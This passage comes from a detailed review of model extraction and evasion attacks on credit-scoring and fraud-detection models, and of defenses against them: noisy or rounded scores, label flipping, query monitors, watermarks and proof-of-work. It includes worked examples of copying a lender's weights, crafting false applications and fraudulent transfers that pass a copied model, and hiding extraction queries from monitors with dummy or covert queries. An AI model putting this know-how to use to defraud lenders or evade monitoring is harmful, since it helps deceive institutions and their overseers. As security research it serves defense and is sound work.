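A lender could instead let both inputs change and report the nearest approved application, (0.307, 0.540). The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the suggested changes, +0.307 in income and −0.460 in debt, are in the same proportion as the weights, and one counterfactual reveals the entire boundary. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual is enough for any number of inputs, provided the lender uses a smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. If the lender minimises the sum of the sizes of the changes instead, the counterfactual can always be one that changes a single input, and the attacker may need one more counterfactual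 than there are inputs.

Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which include a safety margin so that the applicant would still be approved after a small change in circumstances. An attacker who knows the size of the margin needs only twice as many queries. These proofs assume exact answers and inputs that can take any value. The attacks recover only the decision boundary, not the probabilities.

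Some attacks also need explanations of what would get an approved applicant declined, which a real lender would seldom give. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) request a counterfactual, then submit it to get a second one. The two counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary at similar distances, which helps a surrogate model place its boundary between them. On two credit datasets, this beat older attacks when queries were few, but the advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

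Explaining only refusals is weak protection against copying. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) studied this case in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*. For a linear model with exact counterfactuals, an attacker needs only one refusal to recover the boundary, so the chance of recovering it after n random queries is 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of possible inputs that the model declines. If v is 30%, five queries succeed 83% of the time.

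They also used 400 queries to train surrogates of neural networks. When the attacker knew the network's structure, the surrogate agreed with the original on 99% of test records from the credit card default data and 96% of those from a home-equity loan dataset. An older method reached 89% and 91%. The older method also used counterfactuals, but less effectively, so we can't tell from this comparison how much an attacker would lose without them.

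### Rebuilding trees exactly

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* describes the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which copies a model exactly. Suppose a lender approves only people with an income above $40,000 and a debt below $15,000. The attacker starts with a box covering incomes up to $200,000 and debts up to $100,000, and submits its centre, an income of $100,000 with a debt of $50,000. The lender declines and returns the nearest counterfactual, which has the same income but a debt of just under $15,000. The attacker then splits the box at that debt.

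The attacker then submits the centre of each new box and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside that box. The high-debt box has none, so everyone in it gets the same decision. The centre of the low-debt box is approved, and its nearest counterfactual has an income of $40,000, so the attacker splits the box at that income. Neither half contains a counterfactual, so the attacker has the complete rule after five requests. Path-finding would need more than five queries to locate just one of the two limits.

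In experiments on census and criminal-justice records, the attack used orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. In the worst case, though, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of splits on each input, so ten splits on each of five inputs could take roughly 100,000 queries.

The bigger limitation is that the attacker must be able to name any region and get the exact nearest counterfactual inside it, for both approved and declined applicants. The experiments produced these answers using an optimisation program with full access to the model. No lender's notice provides such answers, and Magara and colleagues note that deployed explanation services rarely do. Attacks that only train a surrogate on counterfactuals are less demanding. In the same experiments, they worked better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the approximate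 ones were more varied.

### Does the explanation help, or just the attack?

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers must compare the same attacker with and without it, using the same number of queries. Many studies also change the search method when they add the explanation, as Oksuz and colleagues point out in their 2026 review. Their own earlier attack, *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), is an example. The attacker starts with a few known records and requests a LIME or SHAP explanation of each. The attacker then changes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, using LIME's bin edges as a guide to how far to move them, and trains a surrogate model on the answers.

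In November 2026, Magara and colleagues examined this attack in detail. They used six datasets and five model families: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. They limited queries to 100 for the smallest dataset and 1,000 for the others.

Magara and colleagues first replaced the explanation's ranking with a random choice of inputs. Compared with the random choice, the SHAP ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points and the LIME ranking by 0.64, both well within the margin of error. The ranking raised fidelity on some targets and lowered it on others, and they found no rule for predicting which.

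Stepping from LIME's bin edges instead of from the current value raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 41 points on a dataset of crops. But the edges are quartiles, which an attacker can also compute from its own data. Across the 12 cases where the service's edges had clearly helped, edges computed this way did 0.7 points better. On the crop data, one record per class was enough to match the service's edges for logistic regression and decision trees. The service's edges had a real advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attacker had no records from most of the classes.

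Their own attack, CUTPURSE, never asks for an explanation. It computes quartiles from the attacker's data and creates varied new records by mixing and altering known ones. It also takes pairs of records with different answers and repeatedly halves the distance between them to get close to the boundary. Then it changes randomly chosen inputs to values just beyond the quartile edges. Averaging the published results over the five model families gives the following fidelity for each dataset:

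| Dataset | Original search, no explanation | Autolycus, edges withheld | Autolycus, full LIME | CUTPURSE, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 50.9% | 49.2% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 52.9% | 51.9% | 59.5% | 72.4% |
| Breast cancer | 72.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Adult (census) | 79.5% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| Nursery applications | 84.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
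| Mushrooms | 72.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.8% |

On the first four datasets, which have continuous inputs, CUTPURSE beat Autolycus without bin edges by 16.3 points and Autolycus with full explanations by 7.0. Of the 16.3 points, 10.5 came from replacing the service's ranking with the attacker's own edges and random choices, and the rest came from the better search. On the last two datasets, where every input is a category, CUTPURSE trailed Autolycus with full explanations by 2.5 points. It can also lose when the query budget is small, because it uses up to 55 of its first 100 queries to create varied records and search for the boundary.

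Most of the average lead of 16.3 points comes from the crops and digits datasets, which have 17 and 10 classes, while a lending decision has two. Adult is the closest of the six datasets to lending data, and CUTPURSE led by only 4.3 points on it. Full LIME explanations added less than one point on Adult compared with the same search without explanations.

Magara and colleagues limit their conclusions to the default settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular classifiers, and to attackers with the advantages that CUTPURSE assumes. They do not claim that explanations are harmless in general, or that the results extend to neural networks or other explanation methods. They also tested SHAP only as a way to choose which inputs to change, so their experiments don't rule out other attacks that use it. For example, an attacker who knows that the target is a logistic regression could read the weights directly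 from exact SHAP values, as in the two-input example.

### What is worth withholding

Hiding reason codes adds little security, and a US lender that hid them would break the law. Hiding LIME's bin edges stops one published attack, but not an attacker who has a few records of their own. Raw gradients and exact SHAP values, however, can reveal the weights of a simple model. Applicants lose almost nothing if a lender keeps these numbers off any endpoint that outsiders can query, because "debt: −0.9" on a log-odds scale does little to explain why they were declined.

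Counterfactuals can make copying easier, but they are hard to give up because they are probably the most useful explanation an applicant can get. Someone who learns that a debt of $12,000 would have been acceptable can plan for it, and someone who sees a wrong debt figure can dispute it. Counterfactuals add little risk if a partner can already choose all the inputs and see exact scores, because a logistic regression is then easy to copy without them. They add the most risk when outsiders see only approvals and refusals and can't set the debt themselves, as is the case for an ordinary applicant.

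Vaguer counterfactuals are a possible compromise, but the evidence for them is mixed. On the home-equity data with 100 queries, Dissanayake and Dutta's surrogates reached 95% fidelity from nearest counterfactuals, 92% from robust ones, and 94% from ones that kept fixed the inputs people can't change. Fidelity dropped to 80% only when the counterfactuals were generated to look like typical approved applicants. These counterfactuals often lie well inside the approved region, so an applicant who followed one might pay off far more debt than necessary.

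Limiting who can get counterfactuals, and how often, seems better than lowering their quality. A lender could give one to each applicant whose identity and income it has verified, and none through a partner's bulk connection. Honest applicants would lose nothing, but an attacker would need a new verified person for almost every point on the decision boundary. Giving no one counterfactuals would protect the model somewhat better, but I expect the extra protection would be small compared with what declined applicants would lose.

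## What can an attacker do with a copied or heavily probed model?

An attacker with a good copy of a scoring model can test false applications or fraudulent payments on it in private, then submit only one that the copy accepts. In experiments on bank data, this got most fraudulent transfers past the detectors, but some detectors still caught most of the attackers. An attacker who wants only one approval may not need a copy. A copy could also replace a paid scoring service, help a rival set prices, or reveal whose records the original model was trained on, although researchers have tested these uses much less on financial data.

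### From a copy to a false application

The attack on the early-repayment model recovered b = −2, w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. Suppose the lender approves a special loan for anyone whose p is at least 0.5, which again requires x1 − x2 to be at least 2.

An applicant at (1, 0) has a p of about 0.27 and would be declined. With the copied weights, the applicant can work out on paper that declaring an income of x1 = 2 is just enough to be approved. The lender sees a single ordinary application. If 100 people at (1, 0) did the same, the lender would expect about 50 of them to repay early, but only about 27 would.

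An applicant who relies on an imperfect copy needs a safety margin. For example, the half-trained surrogate approves people when x1 − 0.8·x2 is above 1.9. For someone with a debt of x2 = 1, it requires an income above 2.7, while the lender requires 3, so a declared income of 2.8 passes the copy but fails at the lender. For someone with a debt of x2 = −1, the copy is slightly stricter than the lender, so any income that passes the copy also passes the real model. An attacker who doesn't know which way the copy errs can declare an even higher income, but a bigger lie is easier to notice.

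On a fraud model, a program can run the same kind of search. It generates candidate payments with different amounts and times, scores each one on the surrogate, and discards those the surrogate flags.

### Evading a bank's fraud detector

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, ran this search on data from a real bank. They trained the bank's detectors on transfers from late 2014 and early 2015. They trained the attacker's surrogate, a random forest, on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013, not on query results. The simulated attacker had access to the victim's account and a month of its history. Since the money had to go to the attacker's own recipient, the attacker could choose only the amount and time of each transfer.

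In one scenario, the attacker tried to send five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts, and held back any transfer that the surrogate flagged. The bank flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions, roughly as many as its staff could check. For comparison, the first column of figures shows how many ordinary simulated frauds each detector missed in validation.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive frauds missed | Victims with at least one fraud caught |
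|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 62% | 68% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 6.4% | 87% | 26% |
| Hybrid with analyst feedback | 10.3% | 84% | 36% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 88% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98% | 5% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75% | 26% |

The bank used Banksealer in practice, but the system also missed most of the ordinary frauds, so its result is weak evidence for the power of the surrogate. The random forest's result is more informative, because it went from missing almost no frauds to missing 62% of them under attack. It still caught at least one transfer from 68% of the victims, because the attacker had to get past it several times. That figure rose to 93% when the attacker split the theft into 20 transfers of €2,500.

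Carminati and colleagues also gave the attacker an exact copy of each detector, and the bank then caught nothing. Against the random forest, the exact copy let through only 32% of the planned transfers, and the attacker stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the €8.1 million stolen with the imperfect surrogate. The exact copy mainly made the theft harder to detect, but against logistic regression it also raised the amount stolen from €16.2 million to €23.2 million.

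The frauds in this experiment were simulations, designed with the bank's experts, and both datasets came from the same bank. A surrogate trained on another bank's customers might do worse.

### When a trick works on the copy but not on the original

Two models trained for the same task usually learn similar decision boundaries, so an input that gets past one often gets past the other. Researchers call this transfer. It is less reliable where the models differ, and estimates of how often it happens vary widely.

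In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered card frauds until a logistic regression accepted them, then submitted the 36 successful ones to a random forest, which accepted 34 (94%). In a side experiment, Carminati and colleagues used similar methods to deceive a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds also got past a random forest. In both studies, the two models had learned from the same data, which should make it easier for frauds that deceive one model to deceive the other.

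The 94% is probably too high as a guide to real attacks. Fok and colleagues moved every input by 2.2 units, including 28 anonymised ones that no card thief could set directly. They didn't check whether random changes of that size would also have made the random forest misclassify the records. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues made that comparison in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They trained a small neural network on the probabilities that a target model returned, altered records to make the network misclassify them, and submitted those records to the target. In most settings, the altered records caused more errors in the target than random noise of the same size, so the network had learned something useful about the target. They tested the full sequence of copying a model and then evading the original, but they used network-intrusion data and let the attacker change every field.

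### Changing only what a borrower can change

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which inputs an attacker can change. Only 13 also considered both the permitted values of each input and the relationships between inputs.

Those relationships matter in lending. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month has an instalment of about $332. If a search lowers the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment alone, the result is an impossible loan that a simple check would reject. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues first ran a search that ignored such rules on Lending Club data, then discarded the invalid records. On average, fewer than four successful changes survived, which makes the model look almost immune. When they recalculated the instalment after every step, 2,071 survived. When they also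 locked the fields that borrowers don't control, they got the 2,832 changes mentioned earlier, so the extra restriction didn't reduce the attacker's success.

A model's accuracy on unaltered inputs doesn't show how well it withstands attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports constrained attacks on Lending Club data. One neural network's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 0.2%, while another's fell only from 66.0% to 56.1%.

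Niewzwaag and colleagues found a milder effect. They changed income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance and credit utilisation in the records of borrowers who later defaulted, and the share of these defaulters that their logistic regression caught fell from 76% to 65%. This may overstate the danger, because each input could move by a tenth of its range and incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million. Unless the data cleaning removed the largest incomes, an applicant in this simulation could inflate their income by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

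In the other two studies, as in FraudBench, the attacker had access to the model's internals. All these results are therefore closer to what an attacker could do with an exact copy than with a rough surrogate.

Lenders can include manipulated records in the training data, a defence called adversarial training. In FraudBench, this restored a neural network's ranking of Lending Club borrowers to about the quality it had without an attack, while clipping extreme values made no difference. However, tests that alter every record by the same amount can overstate the benefit, because real applicants' lies would vary in size. Niewzwaag and colleagues' retrained models separated good and bad borrowers better under attack than on honest data, which the researchers attribute to the models learning to recognise the attack's fixed step size.

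### Probing the live model without a copy

The applicant at (1, 0) only needs to find the income that gets the loan, which takes about a dozen applications to the lender's endpoint using binary search. This is far less work than copying the whole model from labels, but it leaves a series of applications from one person with conflicting incomes. A copy becomes worthwhile when the attacker wants to help many applicants or needs to avoid suspicion.

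With more inputs, the attacker can make random changes and keep those that improve the score. Zeng and colleagues tested this kind of search without using the model's internals. On Lending Club data, it changed about 2,800 answers from a neural network but only 290 from boosted trees. Most of the altered records broke the data's rules, and the search could change any field, so a real borrower would succeed less often.

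Card fraudsters have a stronger reason to attack a model without copying it first. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) argues that labelled fraud data are so scarce that attacks using a surrogate model are extremely hard to carry out, and proposes an attack that learns by trial and error instead. A fraudster with a set of stolen cards can use some of them for these trials. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes earlier work that framed the problem this way, as maximising revenue from a limited supply of cards. Each failed attempt may make a card unusable, so these queries cost the fraudster more than the endpoint charges.

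The argument that training data is scarce applies most strongly to surrogates trained on past frauds, as in Carminati and colleagues' experiment. An attacker who can query the detector can use its outputs as labels and needs only realistic transactions to submit.

### Avoiding fees and competing with the owner

A merchant that pays for fraud scores already holds thousands of transactions with the scores attached. If the service charged 3 cents a transaction, a merchant with two million transactions a year would pay $60,000. The merchant could reduce that bill by training a surrogate model on its own logs, using it to score the obvious cases and paying the service only for the doubtful ones. The surrogate would lack the service's transaction history, and it would get worse as fraudsters changed their methods.

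A rival lender could use a copy to undercut the owner on safe borrowers. If the copy predicts that the owner will offer a safe borrower 14%, the rival can offer 13.5%, and it can avoid lending to riskier borrowers. The owner is then left with a riskier mix of loans than its prices were set for. The copy would also reproduce the owner's mistakes, but the rival could correct some of them with its own repayment records. Both uses are plausible given the prices involved, but the experiments described here don't measure either one.

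### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. A lender's training data consist largely of past borrowers' records, so a correct guess can reveal that someone once had a loan there. The attack works because some models fit their training records more closely than new ones, so their predictions on those records are more confident or more stable.

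Doing this through the endpoint can take hundreds of queries per person. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) first copies the model from the labels it returns, then tests people on the copy without querying the original again. On shopping, location and hospital data, this was within about 1% of the accuracy of attacking the original directly. The strongest versions of the method need many queries to make the copy, so it makes sense mainly for an attacker with many people to check. If the endpoint returns explanations, *XposedMIA* (2026) needs only a small calibration set and then one explanation per person.

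None of those three datasets is about credit, and simple credit models probably leak much less. A logistic regression with three parameters, fitted to 100,000 loans, retains almost nothing about any one borrower. Large neural networks and deep trees can memorise more.

### What stands between a good score and the money

Verification is the most direct obstacle. The applicant who declares x1 = 2 may have to show a pay stub, and the copied model doesn't help forge one. But it does show which fields are worth lying about, so the attacker can concentrate on the ones the lender seldom checks.

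Dependencies between inputs can work for or against the attacker. If a lender calculates the debt-to-income ratio from declared income, an applicant who overstates their income improves both inputs. In payments, each fraud makes the next one harder to hide, because the detector also uses totals such as the number and value of transfers in the past 30 days. An attacker can't set these totals directly, and many combinations of inputs that would evade detection couldn't result from any sequence of transfers.

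A bank may also spot a fraud after it has passed the model, and trace or recover the money. In lending, however, the delay in detection mostly helps the attacker. The lender may discover a false income only when the borrower stops paying, and even then the default looks much like an honest one. It may take many such defaults before the lender suspects that somebody has learned its rule.

Retraining a model can make a copy of it less useful to an attacker, but perhaps less so than lenders hope. Carminati and colleagues trained a surrogate on data more than a year older than the detector's, and it got 62% of the large transfers past the random forest. A surrogate trained on the detector's own data got 59% past. Older data apparently did not weaken the attack while customers' habits stayed similar. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that banks that regularly retrain on newly confirmed frauds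 would be harder to attack.

### Lying to the model and improving for it

The applicant at (1, 0) could also get the loan by paying down debt until x2 = −1. The sum is again zero and the score is 0.5, so the model can't distinguish this applicant from the one who lied about income. The lender should care about the difference, because the applicant who paid down debt really does owe less, and the score describes their actual position. A lender that explains its decisions would want applicants to use the rule this way, and doing so is not an attack on the model.

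Some truthful changes are harder to judge. A person can pay off a card the day before applying and borrow the money back a week later, or pay a stranger to share a good credit line. The inputs are accurate on the day, but the person is no more likely to repay. A lender therefore needs to check both whether a change is honest and whether it lowers the lender's risk.

Robustness tests tend to blur the distinction between real changes in a borrower's finances and false or temporary ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues lower a defaulter's revolving balance and still count the person as a defaulter. That is correct if the lower balance is false or temporary. If the person really paid off the debt, the loan might have turned out differently, and a higher score would have been correct.

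## Can altered scores or query monitoring prevent copying?

A lender can slow copying by returning less exact scores, and it can catch some attackers by monitoring their queries. Neither measure reliably stops a patient attacker, and simple models are especially hard to protect. Noise strong enough to spoil a copy also changes the results of honest applicants, because an attacker can average the noise out over thousands of scores while an applicant gets only one.

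### Rounding the score

Three queries to the early-repayment model gave its exact weights, b = −2, w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. If the lender rounds its scores to two decimals, the attacker receives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05, and the same algebra gives b ≈ −1.99, w1 ≈ 1.00 and w2 ≈ −0.95. In the copy, someone with a debt of x2 = 1 needs an income of 2.95 to reach a score of 0.5, compared with 3 in the lender's model.

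Most of this error comes from the score of 0.05. Log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1, so a rounding step there covers a wider range of log-odds. An attacker can reduce the error by choosing queries that score closer to 0.5.

An attacker can still copy the model when scores are rounded to one decimal, but it takes more queries. The third query now returns 0.0, which has no finite log-odds, so the attacker instead searches for the incomes at which the rounded score changes. With debt at 0, the score changes from 0.2 to 0.3 at an income of 0.901, where the true probability is 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.099. It changes from 0.3 to 0.4 at an income of 1.381, where the probability is 0.35 and the log-odds are −0.619. Income and log-odds both rose by 0.48, so w1 is 1, and either point then gives b. A third search, at a debt of x2 = 1, gives w2. Each search takes about 13 queries, so rounding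 raises the total from 3 queries to about 40.

Letter ratings protect the model better if the lender keeps the cut-offs between them secret. An attacker can still find where the letter changes, but doesn't know the probability at that point, so learns only the ratios between the weights.

Rounding does little to protect neural networks from copying either. *ES Attack* (2020) reports copying experiments on image classifiers. Rounding lowered the copy's accuracy from 80.8% to 80.3% on small colour photographs, and the copy was more accurate with rounding on handwritten digits. Returning only the highest class probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy on the photographs to 69.6%. That option is useless for a model with two outcomes, because either probability reveals the other.

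### Returning only labels

Hiding the score entirely makes copying harder, especially for decision trees. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that if a defence changes the scores but never the most likely class, an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the class. Similarly, if a lender adds noise to a score but always keeps it on the same side of the cut-off, an attacker can still use the decision. The noise can't protect the model better than returning only "approve" or "decline" would, and it gives honest users misleading numbers.

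To protect the model better than returning only labels does, the lender has to make some of those labels wrong. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) models this kind of defence as randomly replacing the true label, and proves that it increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor. Suppose a lender flips each label with 20% probability, independently for each query. An attacker who sends the same query 15 times and takes the majority answer gets the wrong label only about 0.4% of the time. Honest applicants still get the wrong label 20% of the time, because they apply only once.

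### Adding calibrated noise

A provider that adds noise to its scores has to decide how much, because the same amount can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the amount based on how much accuracy the provider is willing to lose. The method is intended for accounts that a detector has already flagged, while all other accounts get exact scores.

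Caliber adds noise to the logits, the raw numbers a model computes for each possible outcome before converting them to probabilities. The noise for each logit is drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². In a model with two outcomes, the gap between the logits equals the absolute value of the log-odds, so a wide gap means a confident prediction that only strong noise can reverse.

The provider first runs the model on a set of test records without noise and finds S, the median gap between the top two logits. It then measures noise relative to that gap, as v = σ²/S². Next, it works out how accuracy falls as v grows and fits this curve:

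Ã(v) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v/v50)^p)

Ã is the accuracy on a scale where 1 means as good as without noise and 0 means no better than guessing. Of the three fitted numbers, v50 sets where the drop happens, p sets how steep it is, and c is a small floor. To reach a chosen accuracy, the provider solves the equation for v and multiplies v by S² to get the variance.

An attacker can try to remove the noise by sending the same query many times and averaging the answers. Averaging M answers reduces the noise from v to v/M, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other method does better in the worst case. To reduce the noise on one input to a usable level v_use, the attacker therefore needs at least v/v_use queries. If v is 0.25 and v_use is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 25 queries for each input.

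The provider can stop attackers from averaging out the noise by generating it from the input, so that the same query always gets the same noise. Averaging 25 identical answers then removes none of it. The attacker instead needs inputs that differ slightly but have almost the same true score. Such inputs may be hard to find for photographs, but on a loan form the attacker can declare incomes of $50,000, $50,001 and $50,002. A lender could round the income before generating the noise, which would force the attacker to use larger steps.

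### How well the noise works

With a curve fitted to each model, Caliber came within an average of 1.4% of the chosen accuracy for eight language models and 1.1% for 25 combinations of image model and dataset, with a worst case of 5.0%. If a provider reuses a curve fitted to other models, the average error rises to between 3.7% and 8.8%, depending on the task.

Wang and colleagues also trained surrogates on the noisy answers. Their image classifier was right 64.0% of the time without noise, and they set Caliber to keep about three quarters of that accuracy. This lowered the classifier's accuracy to 47.2% and the surrogates' from about 60% to about 50%. So the copies were more accurate than the noisy service an honest customer would get if wrongly flagged. Repeating each query 16 times with fresh noise brought the surrogate back to 60.4%, about the same as without the defense. When the noise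 depended on the input, 16 repeats left it at 50.3%.

The bound of v/v_use applies to recovering one clean answer. Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't cover extraction, in which an attacker combines information from many different inputs, and that nobody has yet proved a minimum number of queries for extraction.

For a logistic regression, this gap matters a lot. The first two-input lender had b = 1.4 and weights of 0.6 and −0.9. If income and debt are unrelated and follow bell curves, the median gap S is about 1.4, and v = 0.25 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to the log-odds. By fitting a straight-line formula to the noisy log-odds from 1,000 different applications, the attacker can recover each weight with a typical error of about 0.03. Tying the noise to the input makes no difference, because the attacker never repeats an application. Raising the number of queries needed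 from 3 to 1,000 improves protection against an ordinary applicant, but a comparison site may send that many in a day.

None of the tests used credit, insurance or payment data. Wang and colleagues warn that scaling by the median gap works less well when scores are highly imbalanced. Fraud scores are usually imbalanced because nearly all payments are legitimate.

### Watching the queries

A monitor can flag customers who seem to be copying the model without altering the answers they receive. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty et al., 2017) describes one that estimates how much each customer could have learned. It trains a decision tree on the customer's queries and answers, then compares how well this tree and the original model separate a set of test records by label. It can also pool the queries of several customers who may be working together. The method suits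 scoring models, many of which are trees. But a comparison site that forwards thousands of real applications would get a high reading even if it never trained a copy.

*PRADA* (2018), an early detector that researchers still use as a baseline, looks for unnatural queries. It measures how far each new query is from the customer's earlier ones and assumes that these distances follow a bell curve when the customer is honest. Attacks that generate queries by changing a few real records in fixed steps disturb this pattern. An attacker can restore it by choosing a different step size, though this may produce a worse copy, or by adding dummy queries. Hiding 6,680 attack queries against a traffic-sign classifier took 41,160 dummy queries. Other attacks go undetected without these changes; PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 artificial images that *ES Attack* submitted.

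*Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a detector for path-finding attacks on decision trees. The detector blocked the attack near the start and raised no alarm on honest query sequences. The experiments also included an attacker who sent 40 cover queries for every real one. At that rate, copying the German Credit tree would take about 70,600 queries instead of 1,722.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) describes a much simpler detector. It converts each text query sent to a language model into a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, then measures how much each batch of 1,500 queries, as a whole, differs from past honest traffic. The alarm threshold comes from comparing batches of honest traffic with one another, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

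| Share of attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged, new detector | Batches flagged, PRADA (adapted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The low false-alarm rate applies to whole batches, and an alarm doesn't show which queries came from the attacker. If an attacker sends 5% of the queries in a flagged batch of 1,500, the other 1,425 come from honest people. Smaller batches would narrow the search, but in a test on part of the data, monitoring batches of 100 queries detected an attacker with the same 5% share only 1.2% of the time.

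The detector also needs clean historical data. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference traffic, it flagged 62.7% of honest batches but only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of queries were attacks. In one experiment, attackers who chose queries that resembled normal traffic lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of their copies also fell from 76% to 67%.

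A lender could try the same comparison on the fields of a loan application, which are already mostly numbers. I expect it would catch the artificial records that many copying methods generate, but it would probably miss copying that uses real applications. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found a similar pattern for language models. The detector recognised an attack that generated its own questions, but could hardly tell honest traffic from queries drawn from a fixed pool of existing questions.

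### What a monitor cannot guarantee

If an attacker's queries look exactly like those of some honest customers, a monitor can't catch the attacker without also flagging those customers. Khilar (2026) derives a bound on detection from this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. If similar honest traffic appears in a share π of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the monitor catches the attacker in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if a lender accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and similar honest traffic appears in half of all weeks, it will catch the attacker at most 2% of the time. A comparison site that trains a surrogate on data from its ordinary business is an extreme case, because its queries are those of an honest customer.

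Monitoring can also mistake some honest customers for copiers. Khilar simulated small groups of accounts running a standard set of maths questions through a chatbot to evaluate it. These groups set off one of the detectors in about 80% of weeks, roughly as often as real copying did. A bank that tests a vendor's fraud score on a prepared set of transactions before buying it could easily trigger the same alarm.

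Even an attacker who doesn't imitate customers may be able to hide. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) gives a method for learning a decision tree through queries that look random to any monitor with realistic computing power. The attacker masks its intended queries with random-looking bits, then uses a secret key to extract what it needs from the full set of answers. The monitor sees every query and answer but learns nothing beyond what it could have learned from random examples. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of recovering a hidden pattern of bits from many sums of those bits, some of which are wrong.

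An ideal monitor would let honest customers use the model freely (completeness) and stop everyone who tries to copy it (soundness). Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves, under a strong version of the same assumption, that no efficient monitor can do both for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent.

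This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that every monitor will fail at a lender. The 2021 method for trees uses yes-or-no inputs and queries that look like coin flips. In real applications, income, age and loan size are related, so coin-flip applications would stand out. The 2023 paper extends the approach to less uniform inputs, but only if they vary independently and the model depends on just a few of them. An applicant who can't set the recorded debt couldn't send such queries.

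### Watermarks and puzzles

A watermark is meant to help the owner prove theft afterwards. The owner changes some answers according to a secret pattern, hoping that a surrogate trained on them will reproduce it. Finding the pattern in a suspect model is evidence that someone trained it on the owner's answers. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the signals from three such methods for language models were often lost when the surrogate was trained. A fourth method, which only compares the suspect's behaviour with the original's, couldn't reliably distinguish copies from unrelated models.

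Watermarks look even less promising for credit scores. To check for one, the owner has to query the suspect model, but a fraudster keeps a copy on a private computer, and a rival's pricing model can be reached only through the rival's application process. A logistic regression with three parameters has almost no room to store a secret pattern, because fitting the model averages out a few altered answers. Each altered score may also be given to a real applicant.

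Proof-of-work makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), the puzzles get harder as the account's queries reveal more about the model, while the answers stay exact. This is fairer than adding noise, since a wrongly flagged customer loses time but still gets the right score. But the extra cost may be too small to matter. If each puzzle takes 30 seconds, 9,600 queries need 80 hours of computing, which an attacker can rent for a few dollars. The same delay would make the service unusable for a comparison site that expects offers within seconds. An attacker could also divide the queries among several accounts to keep the puzzles easy.

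### Who could accept a noisy score?

Suppose a detector wrongly flags someone who applies to the first two-input lender. The applicant has average income and debt and a score of about 0.80, above the cut-off of 0.75. If the lender adds noise with v = 0.25 and decides on the noisy score, it refuses this applicant 38% of the time. It also approves 27% of applicants whose true score is 0.62.

The overall accuracy figure would not show this. If the model's probabilities are correct, its accuracy falls only from about 78% to 74%. That keeps 95% of the original accuracy, the mildest setting Wang and colleagues tested. They measure how often the most likely outcome is correct, which with two outcomes depends on whether the score is above 0.5. A lender with a cut-off of 0.75 has many more applicants near that cut-off than near 0.5.

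I think lenders should be more cautious about flagging accounts when the penalty is noise instead of a ban, although Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag more aggressively in that case. Someone who is locked out knows it and can complain, but a refusal caused by noise looks like an ordinary decision. A US lender would also have to give reasons for the refusal, and no reason code could truthfully explain one caused by random noise. Wang and colleagues do say that providers should check whether their detector treats some groups worse than others, and should keep the noise out of safety-critical uses.

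A lender could avoid most of the harm by making its decision on the exact score and adding noise only to the score it shows. The decision would still give an attacker a correct label, so the noise would protect the probabilities but not the boundary between approval and refusal. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the recipient does with the score:

| Use of the score | Effect of noise | Acceptable? |
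|---|---|---|
| A lender or insurer decides on a person with it | Some people get the wrong decision by chance | No |
| An auditor checks for unequal treatment | Similar people seem to get different treatment | No |
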